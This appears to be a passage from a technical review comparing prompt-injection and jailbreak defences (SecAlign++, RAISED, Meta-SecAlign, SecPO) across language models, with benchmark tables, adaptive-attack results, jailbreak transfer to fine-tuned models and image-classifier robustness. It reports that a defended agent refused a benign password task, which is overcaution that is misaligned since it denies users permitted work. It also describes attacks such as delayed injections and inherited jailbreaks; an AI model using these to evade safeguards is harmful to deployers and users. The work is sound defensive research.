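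The three models have different architectures. Gemma is a transformer in which some attention layers cover only nearby text. Nemotron is the hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers described earlier. Qwen3.8-27B mixes ordinary attention layers with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. The models also differ in size, pre-training data and instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show that architecture caused any difference between them. But every model received both defences, so the experiment is a small crossed design.

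### Two training objectives

The first defence, SecAlign++, uses a recipe from *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, which now goes by the name Meta-SecAlign. It has three steps:

1. Take an instruction and the data that goes with it, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette". Insert an unrelated instruction, such as a question about the origins of yoga, before or after the data.
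2. Ask the undefended model to answer the clean request, and keep the recipe as the preferred answer. Ask it the yoga question separately, and keep that reply as the rejected answer.
3. Show the model the text with the injection, and adjust its weights to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.

The prompt format labels the data as untrusted, so the model can learn which parts of its input it should take instructions from. The third step uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this quantity:

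loss = −log σ(β × (gain for preferred answer − gain for rejected answer))

Each gain is the answer's log probability under the model being trained minus its log probability under the undefended model, with the injected text as input both times. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 here. Both gains start at zero, so the loss starts at 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the recipe by 5 and lowers that of the yoga answer by 15, the loss falls to 0.13.

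The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops more. Dhouib and colleagues argue that this lets a model drift from its original behaviour on ordinary text.

Their own defence, RAISED, trains the model to behave as though the injection were absent:

1. The undefended model invents a task with a small simulated world, three to six software tools, a user's request and a check for whether the task is finished. It then attempts the task, and the researchers keep only the solutions that pass the check.
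2. In a separate session, the same model writes injections for some of the tools' outputs, without seeing the user's request.
3. The researchers record the probabilities that the undefended model gives to possible next tokens at each point in the clean solution.
4. They train a copy of the model to reproduce those probabilities, using clean text for about half of the examples and injected text for the rest.

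The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the undefended model assigns 90% to one token and 10% to another, while the copy assigns 50% to each when given the injected text. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two models' probabilities match.

Dhouib and colleagues used 10,000 training examples for RAISED and about 5,000 for SecAlign++, so the comparison between the defences is uneven. Comparing models within one defence is fairer, though the data still differed somewhat because each model generated its own answers for SecAlign++ and its own tasks for RAISED.

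### The three models before and after

The table gives attack success rates. Dhouib and colleagues tested each undefended model once, and the figures after training are averages over three random seeds, plus or minus the standard deviation. InjecAgent, which has a base and an enhanced setting, mainly tests whether a model will call a tool that serves the attacker. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which some outside instructions are legitimate.

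| Benchmark | Model | Before | After SecAlign++ | After RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Gemma | 39.5% | 1.1 ± 0.2% | 1.0 ± 0.3% |
| AgentDojo | Nemotron | 11.7% | 4.0 ± 0.7% | 0.5 ± 0.1% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen | 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.1% | 0.9 ± 0.4% |
| AgentDyn | Gemma | 53.4% | 1.0 ± 0.1% | 1.6 ± 1.8% |
| AgentDyn | Nemotron | 17.6% | 7.8 ± 0.3% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| AgentDyn | Qwen | 4.2% | 1.5 ± 0.2% | 0.1 ± 0.2% |
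| InjecAgent, base | Gemma | 1.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, base | Nemotron | 26.7% | 6.4 ± 0.9% | 3.5 ± 0.5% |
| InjecAgent, base | Qwen | 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.1 ± 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | Gemma | 0.4% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | Nemotron | 33.7% | 8.8 ± 1.4% | 1.0 ± 0.6% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced | Qwen | 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |

Security fine-tuning removed most of the initial gap in robustness between models. On AgentDojo, the best and worst models began 33.7 percentage points apart. They finished 2.9 points apart after SecAlign++ and half a point apart after RAISED.

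Fine-tuning also changed the models' order of robustness. On both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Qwen was the most robust model before fine-tuning and Gemma the least. After SecAlign++, Gemma was the most robust and Nemotron the least, so the Spearman correlation with the starting order was −0.5 on each benchmark. After RAISED, the correlation was 0.5 on each.

The reversal under SecAlign++ is too large to be explained by the choice of seed. Gemma and Nemotron finished 6.8 points apart on AgentDyn, with standard deviations of 0.3 points or less. The order after RAISED is much less certain. On AgentDojo, all three models finished between 0.5% and 1.0%, and the standard deviations are nearly as large as the gaps. Gemma's 1.6 ± 1.8% on AgentDyn means that at least one of its three runs scored above 3%, so a single run could have put Gemma either well ahead of Nemotron or well behind it. Scores this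 close to zero can show that the defence worked against these attacks but can't reliably rank the models.

The models also improved by very different factors, unlike those in the FAR AI experiments. SecAlign++ cut Gemma's AgentDojo rate by a factor of 36 and the other two models' rates by a factor of about 3.

InjecAgent results before training were a better predictor than AgentDojo results of which model would be least robust afterwards. Nemotron was by far the least robust on InjecAgent before training, and after SecAlign++ it was the least robust on every benchmark. One possible reason is that an AgentDojo attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Undefended Nemotron completed 48.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, against 84.5% for Gemma, so it may also have failed at many of the attackers' tasks. Many InjecAgent attacks need only one tool call, which a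 less capable model can manage. With only three models, however, a random guess would pick the least robust one a third of the time.

Nemotron's ranking also depends on when training stopped. Dhouib and colleagues used 313 training steps for the main comparison. When they continued to 625, Nemotron's rate fell to 0.7% on AgentDojo and 3.0% on AgentDyn, while Gemma gained little. That would put Nemotron about level with Gemma or slightly ahead on AgentDojo. However, Nemotron's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

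A model can also have a low attack success rate because it has become reluctant to act. In one benign task, a user asked Gemma to change a password, and a tool emailed the verification code to an inbox the model could read. The original model fetched the code and completed the task, but a defended version stopped and asked the user for the code. With no attack present, the original Gemma completed 61.7% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 45.6% with SecAlign++ and 60.0% with RAISED.

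In a separate comparison, the researchers trained five versions of Gemma, varying the training data and the objective. All five had attack success rates between 0.5% and 2.3% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but they completed from 17.5% to 60.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks. For a team choosing between defended models, this difference in usefulness could matter more than the remaining difference in robustness to fixed attacks.

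### Four more models with one defence

Chen and colleagues used Meta-SecAlign on four other models, which provides a second test of whether models keep the same robustness ranking after training. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate before and after training, in percent. The last column gives the correlation between the two rankings, calculated from these rates and adjusted for ties.

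| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 14.7 → 1.9 | 4.9 → 1.2 | 3.4 → 0.7 | 26.7 → 2.2 | 1.00 |
| InjecAgent | 53.8 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 0 | 3.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 2.3 | 0.40 |
| SEP | 99.7 → 4.0 | 96.2 → 5.4 | 97.3 → 5.8 | 98.9 → 6.4 | −0.20 |
| AlpacaFarm | 95.7 → 0.5 | 87.0 → 3.4 | 100 → 1.0 | 100 → 0 | −0.63 |
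| TaskTracker | 19.6 → 0.2 | 33.4 → 0.1 | 13.9 → 0.2 | 30.8 → 0.1 | −0.89 |

All four models kept their order on AgentDojo, and the order nearly reversed on TaskTracker, but neither result is strong evidence. Four models have 24 possible orders, so across five benchmarks there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one perfect match even if starting and final scores were unrelated. On TaskTracker, the final attack success rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. On SEP and AlpacaFarm, the attacks succeeded against nearly every undefended model, so the starting order also means little. Training brought every rate on the five benchmarks down to 6.4% or less, regardless of where it started.

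These results may not carry over to models that reason in writing before they answer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) notes that SecAlign's developers left such models for future work. Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning switched off.

### Whether a state space hybrid can be defended

Nemotron is the nearest available test of whether defensive fine-tuning works on an architecture with a fixed-size hidden state. RAISED cut the success rate of attacks on Nemotron to between 0.5% and 3.5% on the four tests, so the Mamba layers did not prevent the model from learning to resist ordinary injections. Dhouib and colleagues did not try passages designed to overwrite the hidden state, so the model could still be vulnerable to them.

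Nemotron did worse than the other models under SecAlign++, but the defence's settings may be responsible. Both defences used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. SecAlign++ added them only to the query, key, value and output projections of the attention layers. Nemotron has far fewer attention layers than Mamba-2 layers, so SecAlign++ probably left most of the network unchanged. RAISED added weights to all the linear layers and used a higher learning rate. Running SecAlign++ on Nemotron with weights added to all the linear layers would show how much of its disadvantage comes from where the weights were added.

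### Attackers who adapt

All the rates so far come from fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also ran GCG, the gradient-guided search, against two Llama models on AlpacaFarm. Before training, it succeeded 87.0% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 98.1% against Llama-3.3-70B. After Meta-SecAlign, the rates were 20.7% and 47.1%. The smaller model was more robust both times, and the gap widened from 11 points to 26. With only two models, the order could have stayed the same by chance, but these rates are at least far enough from zero to compare meaningfully, unlike the 0.5% success rate of fixed attacks against the defended 70B model on the same benchmark.

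Newer attacks have succeeded more often. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *SecPO* that the strongest adaptive injections succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They also tested Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo with an attacker that revises its injections and has 800 attempts at each task. The attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against the Meta-SecAlign version, compared with the 2.2% that Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported for that version with fixed attacks. Some of that rise comes from the number of attempts, since 800 tries would produce more successes even if the attacker learned nothing from them.

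Other defences show smaller but substantial gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the worst fixed attack with the worst adaptive attack for each of several defences on Qwen3-4B. The average attack success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. One group of defences, which includes Meta-SecAlign, had low rates under fixed attacks but rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones.

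SecPO adds adversarial training to Meta-SecAlign, in which an attacking model makes up to 240 attempts to strengthen each injection before the defended model trains on it. SecPO also changes the DPO loss. Meta-SecAlign compares the model in training with the undefended model's response to injected text, which keeps the model in training partly tied to insecure behaviour. SecPO uses the undefended model's response to clean text instead, much as RAISED does. With both changes, the adaptive attack on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded on 8.8% of tasks.

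The same starting model therefore ended up with a rate of 78.8% or 8.8%, depending on the defence. A red team that tested only the undefended Qwen could not have told the bank which rate to expect.

If this account of the DPO loss is right, starting robustness should matter more under Meta-SecAlign than under SecPO or RAISED, because only Meta-SecAlign's loss depends on how the starting model responds to injected text. Testing this would take several starting models, both kinds of loss and adaptive attacks. Dhouib and colleagues had the models and both kinds of loss, but their adaptive test failed. They used PISmith, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. In most cases the attacker never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They don't count this as evidence of robustness and claim only that RAISED resists fixed attacks.

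Injected text still affects the internal activity of the defended versions of Gemma, and a better attack might be able to exploit the remaining effect. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on 88 pairs of clean and injected texts. At the layer where the injection had the most effect, it changed activity by 45% in the original model, 29% in the SecAlign++ version and 23% in the RAISED version.

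### Gains that stop at one kind of attack

Delaying an injection can get around some of this training. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes injections that take effect only after the user's next message. Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of immediate injections against a 70B Llama model from 18.7% to 0.0%, but delayed ones still succeeded in 11.8% of 2,002 trials. By the time a delayed injection takes effect, the hostile instruction is part of the conversation history and the newest message is from the user. Meta-SecAlign's training examples have only one turn, so they don't cover this case.

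Jailbreak research had already found a similar gap between ordinary tests and optimised attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used GCG to search for short strings, called triggers, that would jailbreak 13 open models. Triggers found on one model transferred inconsistently to others, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, although earlier work had suggested they would work on most models. Models trained with preference methods were especially resistant, and even triggers optimised directly on them often failed.

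Models made safe by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good answers, were much easier to break with optimised triggers than preference-trained models, producing harmful replies sooner and more often. Without a trigger, they could look almost as safe. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama 2 7B on Saferpaca, a set of instructions with a few hundred safety examples, and the resulting model gave harmful replies to 2.1% of unsafe requests on average. Another copy, trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers, did so for 0.2%. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta built from the same pre-trained model using preference training, gave no harmful replies. Models with the same pre-training therefore ended up with different robustness, though the training method may not be the only cause, because Meta's version probably also had much more safety training.

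Later results make preference training look less protective, at least against prompt injection. Adaptive attacks defeat SecAlign-type defences, which are a form of preference training. In the comparison on Gemma, supervised fine-tuning had a lower attack success rate on AgentDojo than DPO on the same data (0.5% versus 1.8%). But that comparison used fixed attacks, and the supervised models in the 2024 study also looked safe until someone optimised an attack against them.

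Defensive fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to refusing. In *Robustness Over Time* (2023, since updated), Liu, Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate under PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, rose from 16.9% to 86.3%, and it improved against two other methods. But its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 83.8% to 52.2%, close to guessing, and it got worse at two other classification tasks.

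Liu and colleagues treat the fall as a loss of robustness, but they don't specify whether the test texts were attacked or clean. If they were clean, the fall shows only that the model became worse at the task. Accuracy rose on two further tasks, although they list one of them among the losses in the text. Both started below 6%, far worse than guessing between two labels, which suggests that the model wasn't answering in the required format. In the same study, the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed a similar trade-off. It was the best of three at resisting jailbreaks and the worst at classification, partly because it often didn't follow the required answer format.

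More recent work on defences routinely measures such side effects, and they aren't inevitable. Nemotron scored 67.8% on short programming problems before any defence. Its score fell to 13.4% after prolonged SecAlign++ training, but only to 66.2% after RAISED.

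## Attacks found on a starting model and reused on its fine-tuned versions

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks found on a model also work on its fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned several released chat models on five tasks each, then tried each starting model's jailbreaks on the five resulting versions. In an early draft of the study, 38% to 70% of the jailbreaks that had worked on a starting model also worked, on average, on its fine-tuned versions.

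The researchers call their starting models "pretrained", but all of them had already had instruction tuning and safety training. The results are therefore about whether attacks that bypass a model's existing refusals still work after more training.

### Five tasks, none of them about security

The main results in the early draft cover the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B. The revised study covers eight starting models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and adds some tests on models with 1.1 to 70 billion. The fine-tuning datasets contain general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), programming tasks (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). None of them teaches cyber security or resistance to attacks, so the main experiments test neither kind of security fine-tuning.

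The training was also light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Harmful requests in plain wording almost never succeeded before or after training. Jailbreaks may carry over less predictably to models that change as much as those in the Kent studies did.

### How many attacks carried over

Tan and colleagues measure inheritance with a transfer success rate. The source is the model on which someone found the prompts, and the target is the model on which they try them again:

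transfer success rate = prompts that succeed on both source and target ÷ all prompts tried

The transfer success rate is a percentage of all prompts tried, including those that never worked on the source, so it can be low even when most working attacks also work on the target. If 35 of 100 prompts work on the source and 24 of those also work on the target, the transfer success rate is 24%, but 69% of the working attacks carried over. A team with a list of known successful attacks needs the 69% figure.

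The table gives the early draft's results for GCG, the gradient-guided attack, on 100 harmful requests. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over the five versions. The "share carried over" is the transfer success rate divided by the success rate on the starting model.

| Starting model | Success on the starting model | Transfer success rate | Share carried over | Success of new attacks on the fine-tuned versions |
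|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 24.4% | 70% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 12.4% | 38% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 41% | 22.8% | 56% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 29% | 12.6% | 43% | 36.0% |

Attacks that worked on a starting model are worth keeping for tests of its fine-tuned versions. Prompts that failed on the starting model rarely worked on them. The published averages imply that fewer than 2% of these prompts worked for any of the four models.

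But when the researchers ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned versions, it succeeded about two to three times as often as the replayed prompts. A bank that retested its assistant with only its old list of attacks would therefore underestimate how often a new attack could succeed.

The fine-tuning task also affected how many attacks survived. Of a separate batch of 250 prompts, 100 worked on Gemma itself, 79 on the version fine-tuned on Dolly, and only 39 on the version fine-tuned on GSM8K. DeepSeek became slightly more vulnerable to the old prompts after training on CodeAlpaca, with 107 working before and 114 after. At least seven prompts that had failed before fine-tuning must have succeeded afterwards, so discarding every failed prompt would miss a few working attacks.

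### Attacks from the model's own source and from unrelated models

A jailbreak found on a starting model could also work on its fine-tuned version because the two models are related, or because it works on almost any model. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested prompts found on unrelated models. They report that GCG prompts transferred best to a fine-tuned version when they were found on its own starting model.

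The early draft gives exact figures for a stronger attack that the researchers developed. They used it on six source models and tried the resulting prompts on the five versions of Llama 2 7B. The table shows transfer success rates in percent.

| Source of the prompts | Alpaca | Dolly | CodeAlpaca | CodeEvol | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (own source) | 59 | 54 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
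| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attacks found on Llama 2 13B transferred poorly to the fine-tuned versions, even though it has the same developer as the starting model and much the same training recipe. This fits Meade and colleagues' results for the same two models. The fine-tuned versions therefore seem to inherit weaknesses specific to one set of weights, so a red team that has attacked the small model in a family can't assume that its prompts will work on the large one.

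The contrast is probably sharper here than it would be for most jailbreaks, because the researchers designed their attack to carry over from a starting model to its fine-tuned versions. In the early draft, however, GCG prompts found on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together succeeded on 24.4% of attempts against DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions, slightly more than the 22.8% for prompts found on DeepSeek itself. Against Llama 3 8B's versions they succeeded on only 0.8%. Searching on two models at once favours prompts that work widely, so the comparison isn't quite like-for-like, but it shows that attacks found on other models can sometimes work as well as those found on the starting model.

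### Telling in advance which attacks will survive

Tan and colleagues also trained linear probes, like the one Fetterman used on Llama. Each probe used the starting model's internal state as it processed a jailbreak to predict whether that jailbreak would also work on the fine-tuned versions. They trained the probes on results from some versions and tested them on others. Accuracy rose in the later layers and reached about 75% or more, so part of what decides whether an attack will survive fine-tuning can already be detected in the starting model.

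How good 75% is depends on how many of the test prompts carried over. For Llama 2 7B, 70% of the working GCG prompts did, so a rule that always predicted a prompt would carry over would be right 70% of the time on such prompts. The researchers describe balancing the test set for a closely related probe, and on a balanced set the same rule would be right only 50% of the time. The early draft reports accuracies between 68% and 92%, but its probes had an easier task because the prompts they had to reject included some that had never worked on the starting model. A probe could reject many of those just by recognising a failed jailbreak.

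A red team could use such a probe to decide which old attacks to retry first. To train the probe, the team would need versions of the same starting model that had been fine-tuned in a similar way to the fine-tuning it planned. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on versions fine-tuned for programming or mathematics would still work on versions fine-tuned for security.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) give a more general explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the source model and how similarly the two models represent the same text internally. Light fine-tuning changes those representations little, which would explain why so many attacks survive it. If so, attacks that barely worked on the starting model should disappear first, and heavy training such as Cisco's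 on security text should remove more attacks than one pass through Alpaca. Neither study tested this on security fine-tuning.

### Defences against inherited attacks

One experiment in the early draft comes close to defensive fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca data mixed with up to 2,000 safety examples, which showed good refusals. The transfer success rate of their own attack was nearly 60% with no safety examples and stayed above 42% at every amount they tried, so most of the inherited weakness remained.

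More targeted training might remove much more of it. Meta-SecAlign stopped most fixed prompt injections, but nobody had optimised those against the starting models.

The revised study proposes a defence called PGP-Guard, which uses a secret key to alter the starting model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's internal representations then no longer match those of the public copy that an attacker can study. The researchers report that this greatly reduced the transfer success rate for every model family they tested, and that the fine-tuned models did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. They also guessed the key at random, ten times for each of three starting models. The best guess for each model gave a transfer success rate of 29.9% on average, so a persistent attacker would still get some prompts through.

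PGP-Guard makes old attacks a worse guide to the model's robustness. Its purpose is to stop attacks found on other models, which helps against an outsider who can't access the fine-tuned model. An attacker who can optimise prompts directly on the fine-tuned model doesn't need those attacks. If the bank used PGP-Guard and then replayed its old list, most of the prompts might fail even if new attacks succeeded as often as before.

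### The same question in image models

Image researchers have compared many more kinds of fine-tuning. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 publicly available pre-trained networks, called backbones. They used four datasets and varied the number of new layers added to the backbone and whether training changed all the weights or only those in the new layers. An attack here is a small change to an image that makes a classifier choose the wrong label.

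Each classifier in turn was the target of attacks found on other classifiers built from the same backbone. This produced about 20,000 pairings of models and attacks, not 20,000 different ways of fine-tuning. The classifiers were also tested against attacks found on the backbone alone, without any knowledge of how it had been fine-tuned.

How well attacks found on a sibling classifier worked on the target depended most on whether training changed all the weights, then on the dataset, and least on the number of new layers. These attacks worked nearly as well as attacks made directly on the target when training changed only the new layers, but much less well when it changed all the weights. Attacks found on the backbone alone stayed effective however the researchers had trained the target, and usually worked better than attacks found on siblings.

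For one backbone, Arakelyan and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the training recipe but not the final weights. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in batch size, the number of images processed before each update. Attacks found on one classifier in a pair worked on the other about as well as attacks found on the backbone, or slightly worse. An attacker with the public backbone therefore gained as much as one who knew every detail of the fine-tuning except the final weights.

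These results support the finding that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, but two of the researchers' choices make inherited attacks look stronger. The transfer rate counts every attacked image that the target gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without an attack. The researchers also compare inherited attacks with a weak attack that has no access to the backbone and can query the target only ten times per image. They say attacks of that kind usually need between a thousand and a hundred thousand queries.

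### Why a list of old attacks doesn't rank models

Suppose the bank fine-tunes both of its candidate models and finds that 30 old attacks still work on each. Fine-tuning could have made the first model vulnerable to five new attacks and the second to fifty, but both would get the same score on the replayed prompts. Foundation-Sec had new weaknesses of this kind that Llama did not have.

The revised study makes it possible to check how well old attacks rank models after light fine-tuning. The table compares GCG prompts found on the starting model and reused on its fine-tuned versions with new ones found directly on those versions. The harmful requests come from two public collections, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct. Figures are percentages averaged over five versions.

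| Starting model | HarmBench, replayed | HarmBench, new | MaliciousInstruct, replayed | MaliciousInstruct, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.0 | 48.8 | 12.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.6 | 27.2 | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 25.2 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.0 | 57.0 | 14.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.0 | 62.0 | 30.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 16.2 | 41.8 | 8.0 | 20.2 |
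| Baichuan 2 7B | 40.8 | 68.6 | 39.8 | 69.2 |

On HarmBench, replayed attacks succeeded about as often against the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B (25.0%) as against those of Llama 3 8B (24.2%), but new attacks succeeded 48.8% and 70.0% of the time. A team choosing between the two based only on replayed attacks would have had no reason to avoid Llama 3 8B, which was the most vulnerable of the eight to new attacks.

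The replayed attacks did better at ranking all eight models. The Spearman correlation between the success rates of replayed and new attacks is 0.69 on HarmBench and 0.98 on MaliciousInstruct. Replayed attacks can therefore give a fair idea of how models rank after light, ordinary fine-tuning, but they can be badly wrong about a particular pair, and the bank has to compare a pair.

Attacking each model afresh before and after fine-tuning tests more directly whether the models keep the same order of robustness. The early draft has figures for this, although the researchers did not use them that way. With AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak method, the success rate rose from 14% to 15.8% for Llama 2 7B, from 46% to 48.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 61% to 63.4% for Gemma, and stayed at 100% for DeepSeek. This left the order unchanged and the rates almost the same. With GCG, the rates rose by 6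 to 12 percentage points and the order again stayed the same, although the starting rates were close enough that chance could have changed it.

Only four models were tested, but the gaps under AutoDAN are wide, so this is reasonable evidence that starting robustness predicts final robustness when fine-tuning is light and unrelated to security. The most robust model depended on the attack. Llama 2 7B was the most robust against AutoDAN and Gemma was the most robust against GCG, both before and after fine-tuning.

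## Image and text classifiers, where many more models have been compared

Most of the experiments on language models so far compared fewer than ten models. Small classifiers take much less compute to fine-tune and attack, so researchers have compared dozens. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), by researchers at Université Laval, Mila and other institutions, covers 40 image backbones from 19 architectures. The researchers fine-tuned each backbone on six small datasets, using two kinds of adversarial training and three ways of adapting the network, which makes 1,440 training configurations. They ran five tests on each configuration, for a total of 7,200 measurements. One test uses unaltered images, so a fifth of the measurements are of ordinary accuracy.

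### Adversarial fine-tuning of an image model

The researchers replaced each backbone's final layer with a randomly initialised one for the new task, such as naming 102 kinds of flower. They then trained the model on attacked images. To attack an image, a program works out which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes the change, and repeats this ten times. No colour value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a person would hardly notice. Training this way takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

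The simpler kind of adversarial training, Classic AT, trains the model to give the attacked image its correct label. The other kind, TRADES, minimises this quantity:

loss = error on the clean image + β × KL(prediction on clean image, prediction on attacked image)

KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, as it does in RAISED, and β is a constant, set to 1 here. The second term is zero whenever the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, even if the prediction is wrong.

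The researchers adapted each backbone in three ways: training all weights for 50 passes through the data, training all weights for 5 passes, and training only the new final layer for 50 passes. They tested the models on unaltered images, images with common damage such as blur or snow, and images altered by attacks under three limits on the size of the change. The models had trained against attacks under only one of those limits.

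### What predicted final robustness

After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the best configuration was a ConvNeXt Base model pre-trained to label ImageNet-22k, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned with TRADES. It averaged 66.0% accuracy across the 30 combinations of dataset and test. ConvNeXt Base is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it.

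Size and training method both mattered. Of the 80 combinations of backbone and loss, the 13 that ranked highest all used the largest networks, with 80 to 90 million weights, and the top ten all used TRADES. Convolutional networks came first on each of the six datasets, despite growing interest in transformers for images, but this advantage comes mainly from ConvNeXt. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are also convolutional, and their versions with ordinary pre-training all ranked 64th or lower.

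Pre-training made a large difference even when the architecture was the same. After full fine-tuning with TRADES, the average accuracy of the study's seven versions of ConvNeXt Base ranged from 48.8% to 66.0%. Some of that range may be due to chance, because the published rankings give one score per configuration, but chance probably doesn't explain all 17 percentage points.

### Whether robust pre-training helped

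The researchers did not measure any model before fine-tuning. But five of their backbones were adversarially pre-trained, which should have made them more robust before fine-tuning. Each has a counterpart with the same architecture and ordinary pre-training on the same dataset, ImageNet-1k. The table gives average accuracy across the 30 combinations, calculated from the published totals for TRADES.

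| Architecture | Frozen, ordinary pre-training | Frozen, robust pre-training | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Base | 18.7% | 11.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 14.6% | 25.2% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| DeiT Small | 9.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| ViT Base | 14.5% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 30.9% |

After 50 passes of full fine-tuning, the robustly pre-trained version was more robust than the ordinary one for three architectures and less robust for two. The robustly pre-trained versions averaged about 2 points higher across all five architectures, but 2.5 points lower without DeiT Small. Starting out more robust was therefore a poor predictor of robustness after fine-tuning.

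The researchers are more positive about robust pre-training when compute is limited. In their rankings, robustly pre-trained backbones take the top eight places when the backbone is frozen and the top four after five passes of full fine-tuning. After 50 passes, the best of them is ninth. The rankings use Borda scores, which give a configuration points for each one it beats in each of the 30 combinations, however small the gap. If an attack reduces most frozen models to almost 0% accuracy, a model that still scores a few per cent will earn many points, even if it does badly on ordinary images.

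This can be misleading. With a frozen backbone and TRADES training, EfficientNet-B0 averaged 1.8%, the same as random guessing, but still ranked 10th of 80. No attack can change the answer of a classifier that gives every image the same label. The FAR AI researchers avoided this problem by counting only attacks on texts that the model had classified correctly.

The researchers also suggest fine-tuning a robustly pre-trained backbone with a different loss from the one used in pre-training. On five of the six datasets, the best model with such a backbone used a different loss. But all five of these backbones were pre-trained with Classic AT, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES, which did better than Classic AT overall anyway.

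### How stable the order was

Freezing the backbone leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged, so the frozen-backbone results are this study's closest measure of the starting model. The next table shows how closely the ranking of the 40 backbones under three other treatments, some of which need less compute, matched their ranking after 50 passes of full fine-tuning with TRADES. The figures are Spearman correlations calculated from the published scores.

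| Treatment compared | By average accuracy | By Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, TRADES | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 5 passes of full fine-tuning, TRADES | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 50 passes of full fine-tuning, Classic AT | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The ranking of the frozen backbones carried over fairly well to full fine-tuning. Size doesn't explain this, because the correlation in average accuracy is 0.76 among the 19 large backbones alone. The researchers recommend the frozen test as a way to find promising models with little compute. Results from shortened full fine-tuning were a worse guide, even though only the number of training passes differs.

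Even with a correlation of 0.77, choosing the combination that scores best when frozen can give a poor result after full fine-tuning. Of all 80 combinations, the robustly pre-trained DeiT Small with Classic AT had the highest average accuracy when frozen, but it finished 39th after full fine-tuning, at 37.2%, against 66.0% for the winner. Choosing only among the 40 TRADES models would have worked much better, since the leader when frozen, EVA-02 Base, finished seventh at 58.7%. Changing the loss could also change a backbone's rank substantially. By average accuracy, CoaT Tiny was 12th of 40 with TRADES and 35th with Classic AT.

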